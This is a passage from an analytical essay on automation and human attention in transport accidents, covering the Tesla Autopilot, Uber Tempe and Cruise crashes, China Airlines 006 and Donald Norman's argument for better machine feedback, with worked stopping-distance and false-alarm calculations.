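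Brown had time to react. At 74 mph, he had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck after coming over a crest 1,132 feet before the junction. NHTSA estimated that he had at least seven seconds. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind him. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs. It also found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, although damage to his phone and one laptop left that uncertain. It concluded that he was not paying attention, but could not determine why.

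### What steering-wheel torque can measure

The 25 seconds, often the first thing people learn about this crash, show only where Brown's hands were. Driving is mainly a visual task, and the NTSB called torque "a poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road with both hands in his lap. So the figure does not prove that Brown ignored the road for 37 minutes. His failure to brake or steer in the last seven to ten seconds is better evidence of inattention.

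In terms of distributed situation awareness, the car and the driver each lacked information about the other. The car's software needed to determine whether he was watching the road but received only a signal about his hands. A brief touch cleared the warning. Above 45 mph, the first warning appeared after one to five minutes without a touch, depending on conditions. At lower speeds, it appeared only on some curves. In practice, a driver could learn that Autopilot required a hand on the wheel every few minutes.

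### The crash as a perceptual cycle

In *Driver error or designer error*, Banks, Plant and Stanton (2018) tried to explain why Brown felt able to leave the driving to the car. They drew two perceptual cycles, one for what was supposed to happen and one for what they think happened.

In the intended cycle, an icon on the instrument panel turns from grey to blue when the driver switches on Autopilot. The change activates his schema for Autopilot, which includes knowing that he has to keep watching. He keeps his hands on the wheel, sees the truck pulling out, and checks the display and the car's behaviour to make sure the car is responding. When he sees that it isn't, he takes over.

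The cruise control could brake at up to half the acceleration of gravity, and at that rate a car needs about 370 feet to stop from 74 mph. A driver waiting to see whether Autopilot would brake might therefore notice nothing wrong until the truck was 3.4 seconds away. To be safe, he has to doubt Autopilot enough to act before it has clearly failed to brake.

Banks and colleagues think a cycle took place in which the same blue icon activated a schema of a car that could manage by itself. Brown took his hands off the wheel, touched it when the warnings came, and otherwise let the car drive. The car stayed in its lane and kept its speed, which they think confirmed the schema. They conclude that both Brown's awareness and Autopilot's had failed by the time of the collision. An attentive driver could have made up for what Autopilot had not detected, as agents are expected to do for one another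 in the theory of distributed awareness.

Long before this trip, each time the car drove without trouble, the driver would have had less reason to watch the road, and so fewer chances to notice what the car had missed. Banks and colleagues note that a system that is reliable 99.9 per cent of the time tends to give people a false idea of its abilities. If Autopilot met something it could not handle on one trip in a thousand, a driver who made two trips a day for seven months, or about 420 trips, would have roughly a two in three chance of never seeing this happen (0.999^420 ≈ 0.66). He would also pass many junctions safely just because other drivers gave way, and he could not tell from this whether the car could detect crossing traffic.

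### The evidence for what he expected

Banks and colleagues could not interview Brown and worked from official reports on the crash. Their direct evidence for his schema is the videos he had publicly posted of himself testing the system. They also say he had about nine months' experience with the car, but Tesla released Autopilot only in October 2015, so he could have used automatic steering for at most about seven of those months.

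Press reports of another video give stronger support than anything the paper quotes. In April 2016, a month before the crash, Brown posted a recording of his car avoiding a collision with a vehicle coming from the side on a highway. He wrote that he "actually wasn't watching that direction" and had noticed the danger only when the car sounded a warning and swerved, according to *Driver killed in Tesla Autopilot crash filmed a close call*. The Los Angeles Times, in *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was ‘very impressed’ with car’s crash-avoidance* (2016), quoted his comment that he was "VERY impressed". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared the video. A driver could easily treat avoiding a vehicle close alongside and avoiding a truck crossing ahead as a single ability, although the first used Tesla's side-collision functions and the second depended on the forward camera and radar.

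Brown's comments could also mean that he knew Autopilot's limits better than most owners, since he wrote that he had done "a lot of testing" of the sensors and software. He had eight speeding violations between 2010 and 2015, all before Tesla released Autopilot, so he may have been willing to take risks regardless of what he had learned from using it.

A record of his earlier trips could help decide between these explanations, for example by showing whether he took his hands off the wheel for longer over the months. The NTSB says the car's memory card typically keeps data for the vehicle's whole life, but the data it received from Tesla covered only the last 42 hours. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that their cycles are subjective and that nobody can validate them.

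They also leave it unclear what was wrong with the schema. In one passage they suggest that Autopilot's reliability had distorted Brown's idea of it. In another they say he failed to activate the appropriate schema when he switched Autopilot on, which implies that he had one. The difference matters in practice because a reminder might help a driver who knows Autopilot's limits and forgets them, but not one who never learned them.

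### An exchange that failed over months

At Kegworth and on flight 447, the pilots missed information that a gauge or an alarm was giving them at the time. Near Williston, Brown received no alert about the truck, only warnings about keeping his hands on the wheel. He was unaware that the system would not brake for crossing traffic, and he needed to connect that fact with the road he was on.

The car had information that could have helped him make that connection. Its software used satellite positioning and map data to classify roads. For much of the trip Brown was on State Road 24, which had no central divider, and the software held the car to 65 mph although he had set 70. When he turned onto US-27A, which became a divided highway, the software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. But US-27A also had junctions and private driveways where a truck could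 cross his path, and the blue icon looked the same as it would on a motorway. Nobody knows whether he noticed the change in permitted speed or concluded anything from it.

An analyst could call this an absent transaction, since the driver received no message about crossing traffic where it applied. That label fits the last minute better than the preceding months, when the driver learned a great deal from the car's behaviour. What he learned was accurate, but only for situations that Autopilot could handle. A warning at every junction might not have solved the problem, because drivers would probably learn to ignore it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

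### The manual and the warnings

Tesla could answer that it had stated the limits. It said in 2016 that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility" (The Express Tribune, 2017). The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads". Drivers had to accept an agreement before first using it, and a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel appeared every time they switched it on.

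The information about roads was less clear than this suggests. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway. Another passage of the manual specified roads with entry and exit ramps, which would exclude US-27A. But Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a central divider, which would include it. NHTSA also found Tesla's manual less specific than some competitors', such as BMW's, which stated that its cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic.

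Hart added that very few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to think they don't need to pay attention. NHTSA took a similar view of manuals, writing that manufacturers have a responsibility to "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

These replies are more convincing about the limits on where Autopilot should be used than about the instruction to stay attentive. Brown did not need to know how the radar worked to keep his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, and the car had prompted him about his hands seven times in 37 minutes. The NTSB concluded that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not follow it. In the perceptual cycle account, he might have stopped taking the prompts seriously because every earlier time, touching the wheel had ended the warning and nothing bad had followed.

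### Designer error, defect and probable cause

Banks and colleagues conclude that "designer error" may describe the crash better than "driver error", because Autopilot's design allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. They present this as a correction to NHTSA, which they say named human error as the primary cause. That phrase does not appear in NHTSA's closing report, though NHTSA did write that the crash appeared to involve at least seven seconds of distraction.

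NHTSA investigated the narrower question of whether the cars had a safety defect, and closed the inquiry in January 2017 without a recall. It found no defect and no case in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. It judged that Tesla had considered misuse, including drivers falling asleep, and had dealt with the unreasonable risks. It also calculated that crashes fell by almost 40 per cent after cars received Autosteer, but the figure covered all the miles they drove, with or without Autopilot. The finding of no defect does not refute Banks and colleagues, because a car can perform as designed even if its design encourages inattention. NHTSA also stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, and a later NHTSA inquiry, which led to a recall, identified a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

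The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation, and added that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance. This finding already includes most of what the reanalysis argues for. Banks and colleagues object that it does not explain why the driver relied on the car so heavily. Their account of learning over many trips is a plausible answer.

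Their cycles leave out the truck driver's perspective, although he had a duty to give way and enough distance to see the car. A witness behind the truck thought the Tesla would have to slow down. Drivers turning across traffic often expect oncoming cars to slow down, and the truck driver may have expected this too, but he refused to speak to the investigators. A full analysis of distributed awareness would treat him as an agent whose expectations also mattered.

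Another fatal crash suggests that the problem was not unique to Brown. In March 2019, a 50-year-old man died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, struck a semitrailer crossing its path, according to the NTSB report *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Two crashes cannot show how often drivers come to rely on the system too much, because nobody investigates the trips on which a driver looks up in time.

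## Tempe 2018: the car detected the pedestrian and did not tell its driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car had tracked her for 5.6 seconds, but it neither braked hard nor alerted its driver in time, and it hit her at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It drove the car round an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped. The safety driver had to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the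 crash from the car's data and video from a camera that faced her.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The driving software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Has not yet detected Herzberg. | Looks down towards the centre console. |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects her. The software labels her a vehicle, not on the car's path. | Still looking down. |
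| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary. | Still looking down. |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Labels her a vehicle and treats it as stationary. | Still looking down. |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Keeps the label and predicts that the vehicle will drive along the left lane. | Still looking down. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown". | Still looking down. |
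| 2.6 | 44.6 | Labels her a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the left lane. | Still looking down. |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Labels her unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her. | Still looking down. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path. Recognises an emergency and holds back braking. | Looks up about 1 second before impact. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. | Looking at the road. |
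| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages as the driver takes over. | Starts to steer left. |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

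Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. The software alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the next lane. Until the last second and a half, neither prediction put her in the car's path. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her one.

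At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than Uber's software allowed. In such cases, the software held back braking for one second, without alerting the driver, to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the driver to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

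The one-second delay before braking has drawn much of the attention, but it probably mattered less than the software's loss of the pedestrian's earlier positions. The software limited braking to 0.71 g (about 7 metres per second squared) and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the limit therefore took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. Even without the delay, a car braking within those limits would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

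### Where the safety driver was looking

The driver looked down for the last time just before the radar first detected Herzberg and looked up about a second before impact. The driver was therefore looking down for most of the time the car was tracking Herzberg. Neither the driver nor the car could compensate for the gap in the other's awareness, because both gaps occurred at the same time.

The glance was long but not unusual for this trip. NTSB investigators counted 23 glances towards the bottom of the console in the last three minutes or so, seven of them lasting at least three seconds. The driver spent nearly 11 minutes looking there in all, 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the previous loop.

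The driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse. She said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which drivers reported unusual events, but its log shows she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service show her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the evidence for what she was watching comes from those records and the direction of her gaze.

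### How much time an alert could have given

A car's stopping distance is *v·t + v²/2a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the deceleration. When it first detected the pedestrian, the Uber car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 65 feet per second. Police found in tests that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on this road, or 29.6 feet per second squared. Braking would have taken 65²/(2 × 29.6), or about 71 feet.

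Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 360 feet from the point of impact when it first detected the pedestrian. The NTSB gives about 350 feet. At 350 feet, the driver had 279 feet, or 4.3 seconds, in which to react and still stop in time. The car would have stopped in about 169 feet if she had reacted in 1.5 seconds, and in 234 feet if she had taken 2.5 seconds.

The NTSB gives a shorter limit of 3.5 seconds. It seems to have subtracted the stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 5.6 seconds before impact. But a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one that keeps its speed, and the stopping-distance formula accounts for this.

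The table repeats the calculation for later moments. The first two distances are the NTSB's and the others come from the recorded speeds.

| Moment | Seconds before impact | Distance left (feet) | Longest reaction time that still allows a full stop (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects Herzberg | 5.6 | 350 | 4.3 |
| The car comes out of a curve | 3.9 | 243 | 2.6 |
| The software first labels her a bicycle | 2.6 | About 160 | 1.4 |
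| The software recognises an emergency | 1.2 | About 73 | Less than 0.1 |
| The alert sounds | 0.2 | About 12 | None |

The driver looked up about a second before impact, began steering almost a second later and braked 0.7 seconds after impact, so she took about 1.7 seconds from looking up to braking. If she had taken about as long to brake after an alert, an alert at either of the first two moments in the table would have left her time to stop.

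These figures show that there was an opportunity, but they do not prove that an alert would have saved Herzberg. A driver who looks up at a chime still has to find the hazard, and Herzberg was not yet in the car's lane. The calculation also assumes full braking from the start. However, slowing down without stopping could have given her time to walk clear.

A bigger difficulty is that there was no reason for the software to sound an alert 5.6 seconds before impact, because it predicted that the object was outside the car's path. A rule that warned the driver about every such object would have sounded constantly on a city street. By the time the software detected an emergency, at 1.2 seconds, even an immediate alert would have come too late for the driver to stop. At Kegworth, the vibration gauge correctly showed which engine was failing, whereas the Uber car's software located the object correctly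 but failed to identify it or predict where it was going. A useful alert would therefore have required better tracking and a different rule about when to warn.

### The failed exchanges

The NTSB does not use the four types of transaction failure, so the labels below are an interpretation of its evidence.

| Exchange | What failed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software to driver | No alert while the car tracked Herzberg or held back braking | Absent |
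| Car to Volvo's emergency braking | Uber's system switched Volvo's off | Absent |
| Company to driver | Perhaps no full account of what the software could not do | Possibly incomplete |
| Driver-facing camera to supervisors | Nobody is known to have reviewed recordings of this driver | Absent |
| Company to state | Uber submitted no safety plan for its tests | Absent |

The alert at 0.2 seconds is hard to place in this scheme. The car issued it, and its content was broadly correct, but it came too late to be useful. None of the four types covers lateness, although getting information to the right agent in time is central to the theory.

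Volvo's factory system could warn a driver about pedestrians and brake for them, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, which could have caused interference, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions, the braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

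Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, slightly below its speed when the braking would have started. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. This makes the disabled braking the best-supported of the missing exchanges, since it could have worked without the driver's attention.

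The evidence that the company failed to inform the driver is much weaker. Her training covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She and other drivers said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of the system was not a factor. It does not record whether drivers knew that the software discarded an object's earlier positions when it relabelled the object, or that it held back braking without a warning. Knowing this would have given her a stronger reason to watch the road, but she already knew that Uber banned phones.

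Uber also failed to learn what its driver was doing. It had a camera pointing at her, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash.

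Until autumn 2017, a second person sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let the company run more cars. The second person, working at a laptop, might not have seen Herzberg but might have noticed a driver watching television. A network diagram of the crash would not show that this person had been removed unless the analyst compared it with a diagram from the year before.

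Arizona asked for a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber always had someone in the car, so it broke no rule by submitting nothing. The NTSB counted the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Calling the missing statement an absent transaction means comparing Arizona with a stricter state, such as California, which required a permit. That comparison is reasonable, but nobody can know whether an Arizona official reading a safety plan would have questioned the single driver or the disabled emergency braking.

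Herzberg was also part of the system. The car and its headlights would have been visible to her at 350 feet, and camera footage shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which can impair judgment. Investigators could not tell whether she had misjudged the car's speed or expected it to slow down.

### Could a watching driver have avoided the collision?

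The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. On this view, the software's errors matter less because Uber had put a person in the car to deal with them. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and concluded that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

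The police had tested visibility at the site four days after the crash, at the same time of night. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at points along Herzberg's likely path. Another officer drove the same car towards the first and reported seeing her from 637 feet away when she stood just off the median. At 44 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

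This is a poor estimate of when a driver on an ordinary trip would have noticed Herzberg. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian. The NTSB noted that the test did not reproduce the relative positions of the car and the pedestrian. At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would probably still have been on the median when the real car was 637 feet away. The test does show that a person at the edge of the road was visible in the dark.

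The NTSB relied on a more cautious argument. When the car first detected Herzberg, it was still in a long curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. It left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after she had entered the left through lane, and from that point an attentive driver would have seen her through normal scanning. By the stopping-distance formula, that driver would have had 2.6 seconds to react, though the NTSB's own figure is 1.9 seconds.

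The police test and investigators' observations at the site both suggest that the car's video doesn't show what a human eye would have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact. A driver who first saw her then would have had to react within about 0.8 seconds to stop in time. But investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than the recording, and judged that the street lights would have lit her path well enough.

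A safety driver might still take longer to act than someone driving by hand, because she must also judge whether the automation will respond. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The car was also starting to slow slightly for a planned right turn. A driver watching the road could have taken this as a reaction to Herzberg and waited, using up some of the 2.6 seconds available.

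A driver watching the road would therefore probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe, though with a smaller margin than the police figure suggests. The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which is consistent with that explanation. But her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. She may have learned from earlier trips that she could get away with watching a programme, or she may just have ignored the rule. The recordings from those trips could have helped to show which.

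### Eight methods and an early verdict

Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash before most of this evidence was public. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, had commissioned the work to choose a method for a trial of road collision investigation, according to the version that Stanton alone wrote for policymakers. The team applied eight methods to the crash:

- AcciMap, with its actor map
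- fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through a tree of causes
- Bow-Tie, another tree-based method
- STEP, which sets out each actor's actions along a timeline
- HFACS, which sorts contributing factors into set categories
- FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in performance combine
- STAMP-CAST, which looks for failures of control between levels of a system
- EAST-BL, which looks for broken links in networks of tasks, people and information

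They judged the eight methods against four sets of criteria. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered all six of Rasmussen's system levels. AcciMap covered six of his seven principles, while most of the others covered five and FRAM only three. AcciMap and fault trees did best on methodological criteria such as reliability and ease of checking, and AcciMap came first on practical criteria such as training and the time needed. Stanton had helped to create EAST-BL, the closest of the eight to an analysis of failed transactions, so the recommendation of AcciMap looks less like favouritism, though the comparison still rests on a single crash.

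The table sets some of their findings and recommendations beside the later evidence.

| Level | Stanton and colleagues | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| International and national bodies | No standards existed for designing or testing automation. | Federal guidance was voluntary, and NHTSA did not assess companies' safety reports. |
| Governments and regulators | Arizona's governor encouraged the tests after a dispute over permits in California. | Arizona required no application if a person was in the car. |
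| Company management and city | Uber should analyse human and technical risks. The city should improve the lighting and fence off the median. | Uber's test division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The street lighting was sufficient. |
| Technical management | Engineers disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride. Drivers worked alone. | Interference between radars and conflicting brake commands were the reasons. Uber had removed the second person. |
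| Driving | The driver had to watch the road, judge the car and make notes on a tablet. | She was not using the tablet before the crash. |
| Equipment and surroundings | Drivers should put phones in the glovebox. | The driver had put her phone at the bottom of the console. |

Their account of the mechanism proved wrong. They wrote that the car had identified the pedestrian on its third attempt and activated the emergency braking, which failed to respond because engineers had disabled it. In fact the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Volvo's system was off throughout. They also wrote, wrongly, that the road had no lighting and that the driver looked up half a second before impact; it was about one second. They could not have known about the discarded positions, the one-second delay or Volvo's simulation, and they did not know how rarely managers had checked the camera.

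Most of the AcciMap analysis's broader conclusions did stand. The NTSB later criticised the same things it had pointed to: the disabled braking, the single driver, the company's handling of risk and the lack of state oversight. This counts in the method's favour, since the analysis looked beyond the driver using only a preliminary report and news stories. But these conclusions depended little on how this crash happened. An analyst could recommend standards, permits and a second driver after almost any fatal crash of a test car. Investigators needed the car's own data to find that the software had discarded its record of where Herzberg had been.

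## Why automation stays silent about what it has detected

The Uber car at Tempe tracked a pedestrian for more than five seconds, and its software held back braking for one of those seconds without alerting the driver. Other automated equipment can also leave operators uninformed. A sensor may register something abnormal that does not meet the condition for an alert, or the sensor may have no alarm, as with the vibration gauge at Kegworth. Automation may correct a disturbance without the operator noticing. It may mark a change in what it is doing with only a small label or icon, as when Tesla's Autopilot icon turned from grey to blue. Or it may issue an alert that does not identify the fault, as on flight 447, where none of the messages mentioned airspeed.

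Designers have good reason to hesitate over the obvious remedy of having the equipment report more, because most alerts are false when hazards are rare.

### How rare hazards make most alerts false

Suppose an alert system checks the road once a second. Let *p* be the proportion of checks at which a hazard is present, *H* the hit rate (the proportion of hazards that set off an alert) and *F* the false alarm rate (the proportion of harmless checks that set one off). Then:

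share of alerts that are true = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The top line is the chance that a check finds a real hazard and sounds an alert. The bottom line adds the chance of an alert when nothing is wrong.

A good detector might detect 99 per cent of hazards (*H* = 0.99) and give a false alert in only 0.1 per cent of safe checks (*F* = 0.001). If one check in 10,000 involves a hazard, then in a million checks the system detects 99 of 100 hazards and gives about 1,000 false alerts, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are true. At one check per second, the driver gets a false alert roughly every 17 minutes and a true one about every 2.8 hours. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made the same argument about real collision warnings. Engineers had built sensitive systems with low false alarm rates, but collisions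 are so rare that only a small proportion of the alerts would be true.

A designer can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more hazards. To see how many more, suppose the system gives every check a danger score, and the scores of harmless and hazardous checks follow two bell curves of equal width. Given the figures above, the centres of the curves are then 5.4 standard deviations apart. The table keeps that distance fixed and changes only the threshold.

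| False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alerts per million checks | Hazards missed out of 100 | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.96 | 100 | 4 | 49% |
| 0.00001 | 0.88 | 10 | 12 | 90% |

With the highest threshold, nine alerts in ten are true, but the system gives no alert for 12 of the 100 hazards. Eleven of those 12 would have scored higher than 99.9 per cent of harmless checks. The equipment picked up a strong sign of danger in each case, but the designer had decided that it was not strong enough to trigger an alert. After an accident, the recorded data will show an investigator the hazard that the machine detected and did not report, but not the false alerts that the threshold prevented.

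The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Needless emergency braking can injure people, whereas a needless chime only makes the driver glance at the road. A system can therefore reasonably alert its driver on weaker evidence than it needs to brake. At Tempe, Uber's worry about false alarms was a much stronger reason to delay braking than to delay a chime.

Even alerts that are easy to produce cause problems if there are too many. An operator who finds that nine alerts in ten are false will reasonably finish what she is doing before she checks the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier work showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. So designers who suppress alerts and operators who ignore them are both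 responding to the rate of false alarms.

### China Airlines 006: an autopilot at its limit

The problem is different when automation corrects a disturbance, because the equipment has already detected that something is happening. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet off California when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) used flight recorder data to trace what the autopilot did next.

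An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right tends to turn and roll to the right. A pilot corrects this mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left, which raised and lowered panels on the wings to resist the roll. At 10:12:30 the wheel was about 7 degrees to the left. By 10:13:10, after the engine had gone out completely, it was at about 20 degrees. At 10:13:43 it reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply.

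Until then the wings had stayed within a few degrees of level. As the aircraft lost more speed, it began to roll to the right, slowly at first. The bank was 23 degrees at 10:14:33 and 64 degrees at 10:14:50, when the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after forces of up to five times gravity had torn pieces off the tail. Two people were seriously hurt.

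The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this flight as a case study in his influential paper *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He argued that the autopilot compensated for a slow loss of power until it no longer could, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The NTSB was more critical of the crew. The flight engineer had told the captain about the engine more than three minutes before the captain lost control. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, which both ended safely. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and to disengage the autopilot, but the captain did neither when the engine first failed to respond. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

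The crew therefore knew about the engine but not how little control the autopilot had left. The NTSB agreed that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the angle of the control wheel showed the problem developing, and the captain did not normally include the wheel in his scan. The attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's bank, was next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, but it showed nothing alarming until the autopilot had reached its limit. A message when the wheel passed 20 degrees would have given him about 100 seconds' warning before he disconnected the autopilot.

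Getting the information late hardly helped the crew. When the captain finally looked at his attitude indicator, it had swung so far that he thought it had failed, and the first officer thought his had failed too. The NTSB found no sign of a fault and concluded that both men were disoriented.

### Norman's case for better feedback

Critics of automation in the 1980s often said there was too much of it and it left pilots out of the control loop. Norman thought the trouble was poor feedback. Existing automation could take over the work in normal conditions but not in all abnormal ones, and it did not keep people informed while it worked. He thought designers should make it either simpler or more capable.

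He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control first to an autopilot and then to a first officer flying by hand. To the captain, both are automation. If the aircraft slowly goes out of balance, the autopilot corrects it without alerting the captain. The first officer would probably say that he kept having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why.

A real incident from 1987 is similar. The flight engineer of a three-engine airliner noticed that the fuel in one tank was dropping although all the engines were drawing from another, and he told the captain. He did not know what it meant, but the captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. A large fuel leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been turning the wheel in front of all three men, but none of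 them noticed until the flight engineer mentioned the fuel.

Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a Boeing 727 simulator. The flight engineer again missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the report of the leak. This was one trial with no comparison group, but it suggests that a moving wheel may not be effective feedback even when everyone can see it.

People don't always speak up either, as one of Norman's own examples shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, after its captain had become incapacitated and may already have died. The first officer made his callouts and got no reply, which did not alarm him because this captain rarely replied. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and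 the other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman concluded that silence from either a machine or a person is dangerous. That is fair, but it weakens his thought experiment, which relies on a first officer who speaks up.

Norman's explanation of why designers leave feedback out is more convincing. An autopilot can make corrections without describing them, so a designer whose task is to keep the wings level can complete it without adding feedback. Pilots need the description only when something unexpected happens, and nobody can specify unexpected events in advance. He admitted that any competent programmer could add a message for a leaking tank or a turning wheel, but that nobody knew how to do it for unforeseen faults.

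Norman also objected to the usual substitute of giving each instrument its own alarm with a single threshold. Even rare false alarms add up across many instruments. If 100 independent alarms each have a false alarm rate of 0.001, the chance that at least one goes off falsely at any given check is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Norman wanted continual, unobtrusive comment of the kind a good crew provides, but conceded that attempts so far had irritated people as much as informed them. In a later essay, he extended the argument to automated cars that require a trained driver to stand by. He expected these drivers to become complacent because the car would work properly for hundreds or thousands of hours.

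### The Cruise crash: a wrong diagnosis and a slow report

By 2023 some cars had no driver on board to inform. On the evening of 2 October, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports Cruise commissioned. Both reports omit or redact some material, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light.

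The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car's software was tracking both her and a human-driven Nissan in that lane. 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 1.9 seconds later, in view of the Cruise car's camera. The software lost track of her soon afterwards. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when immediate braking could still have avoided the impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

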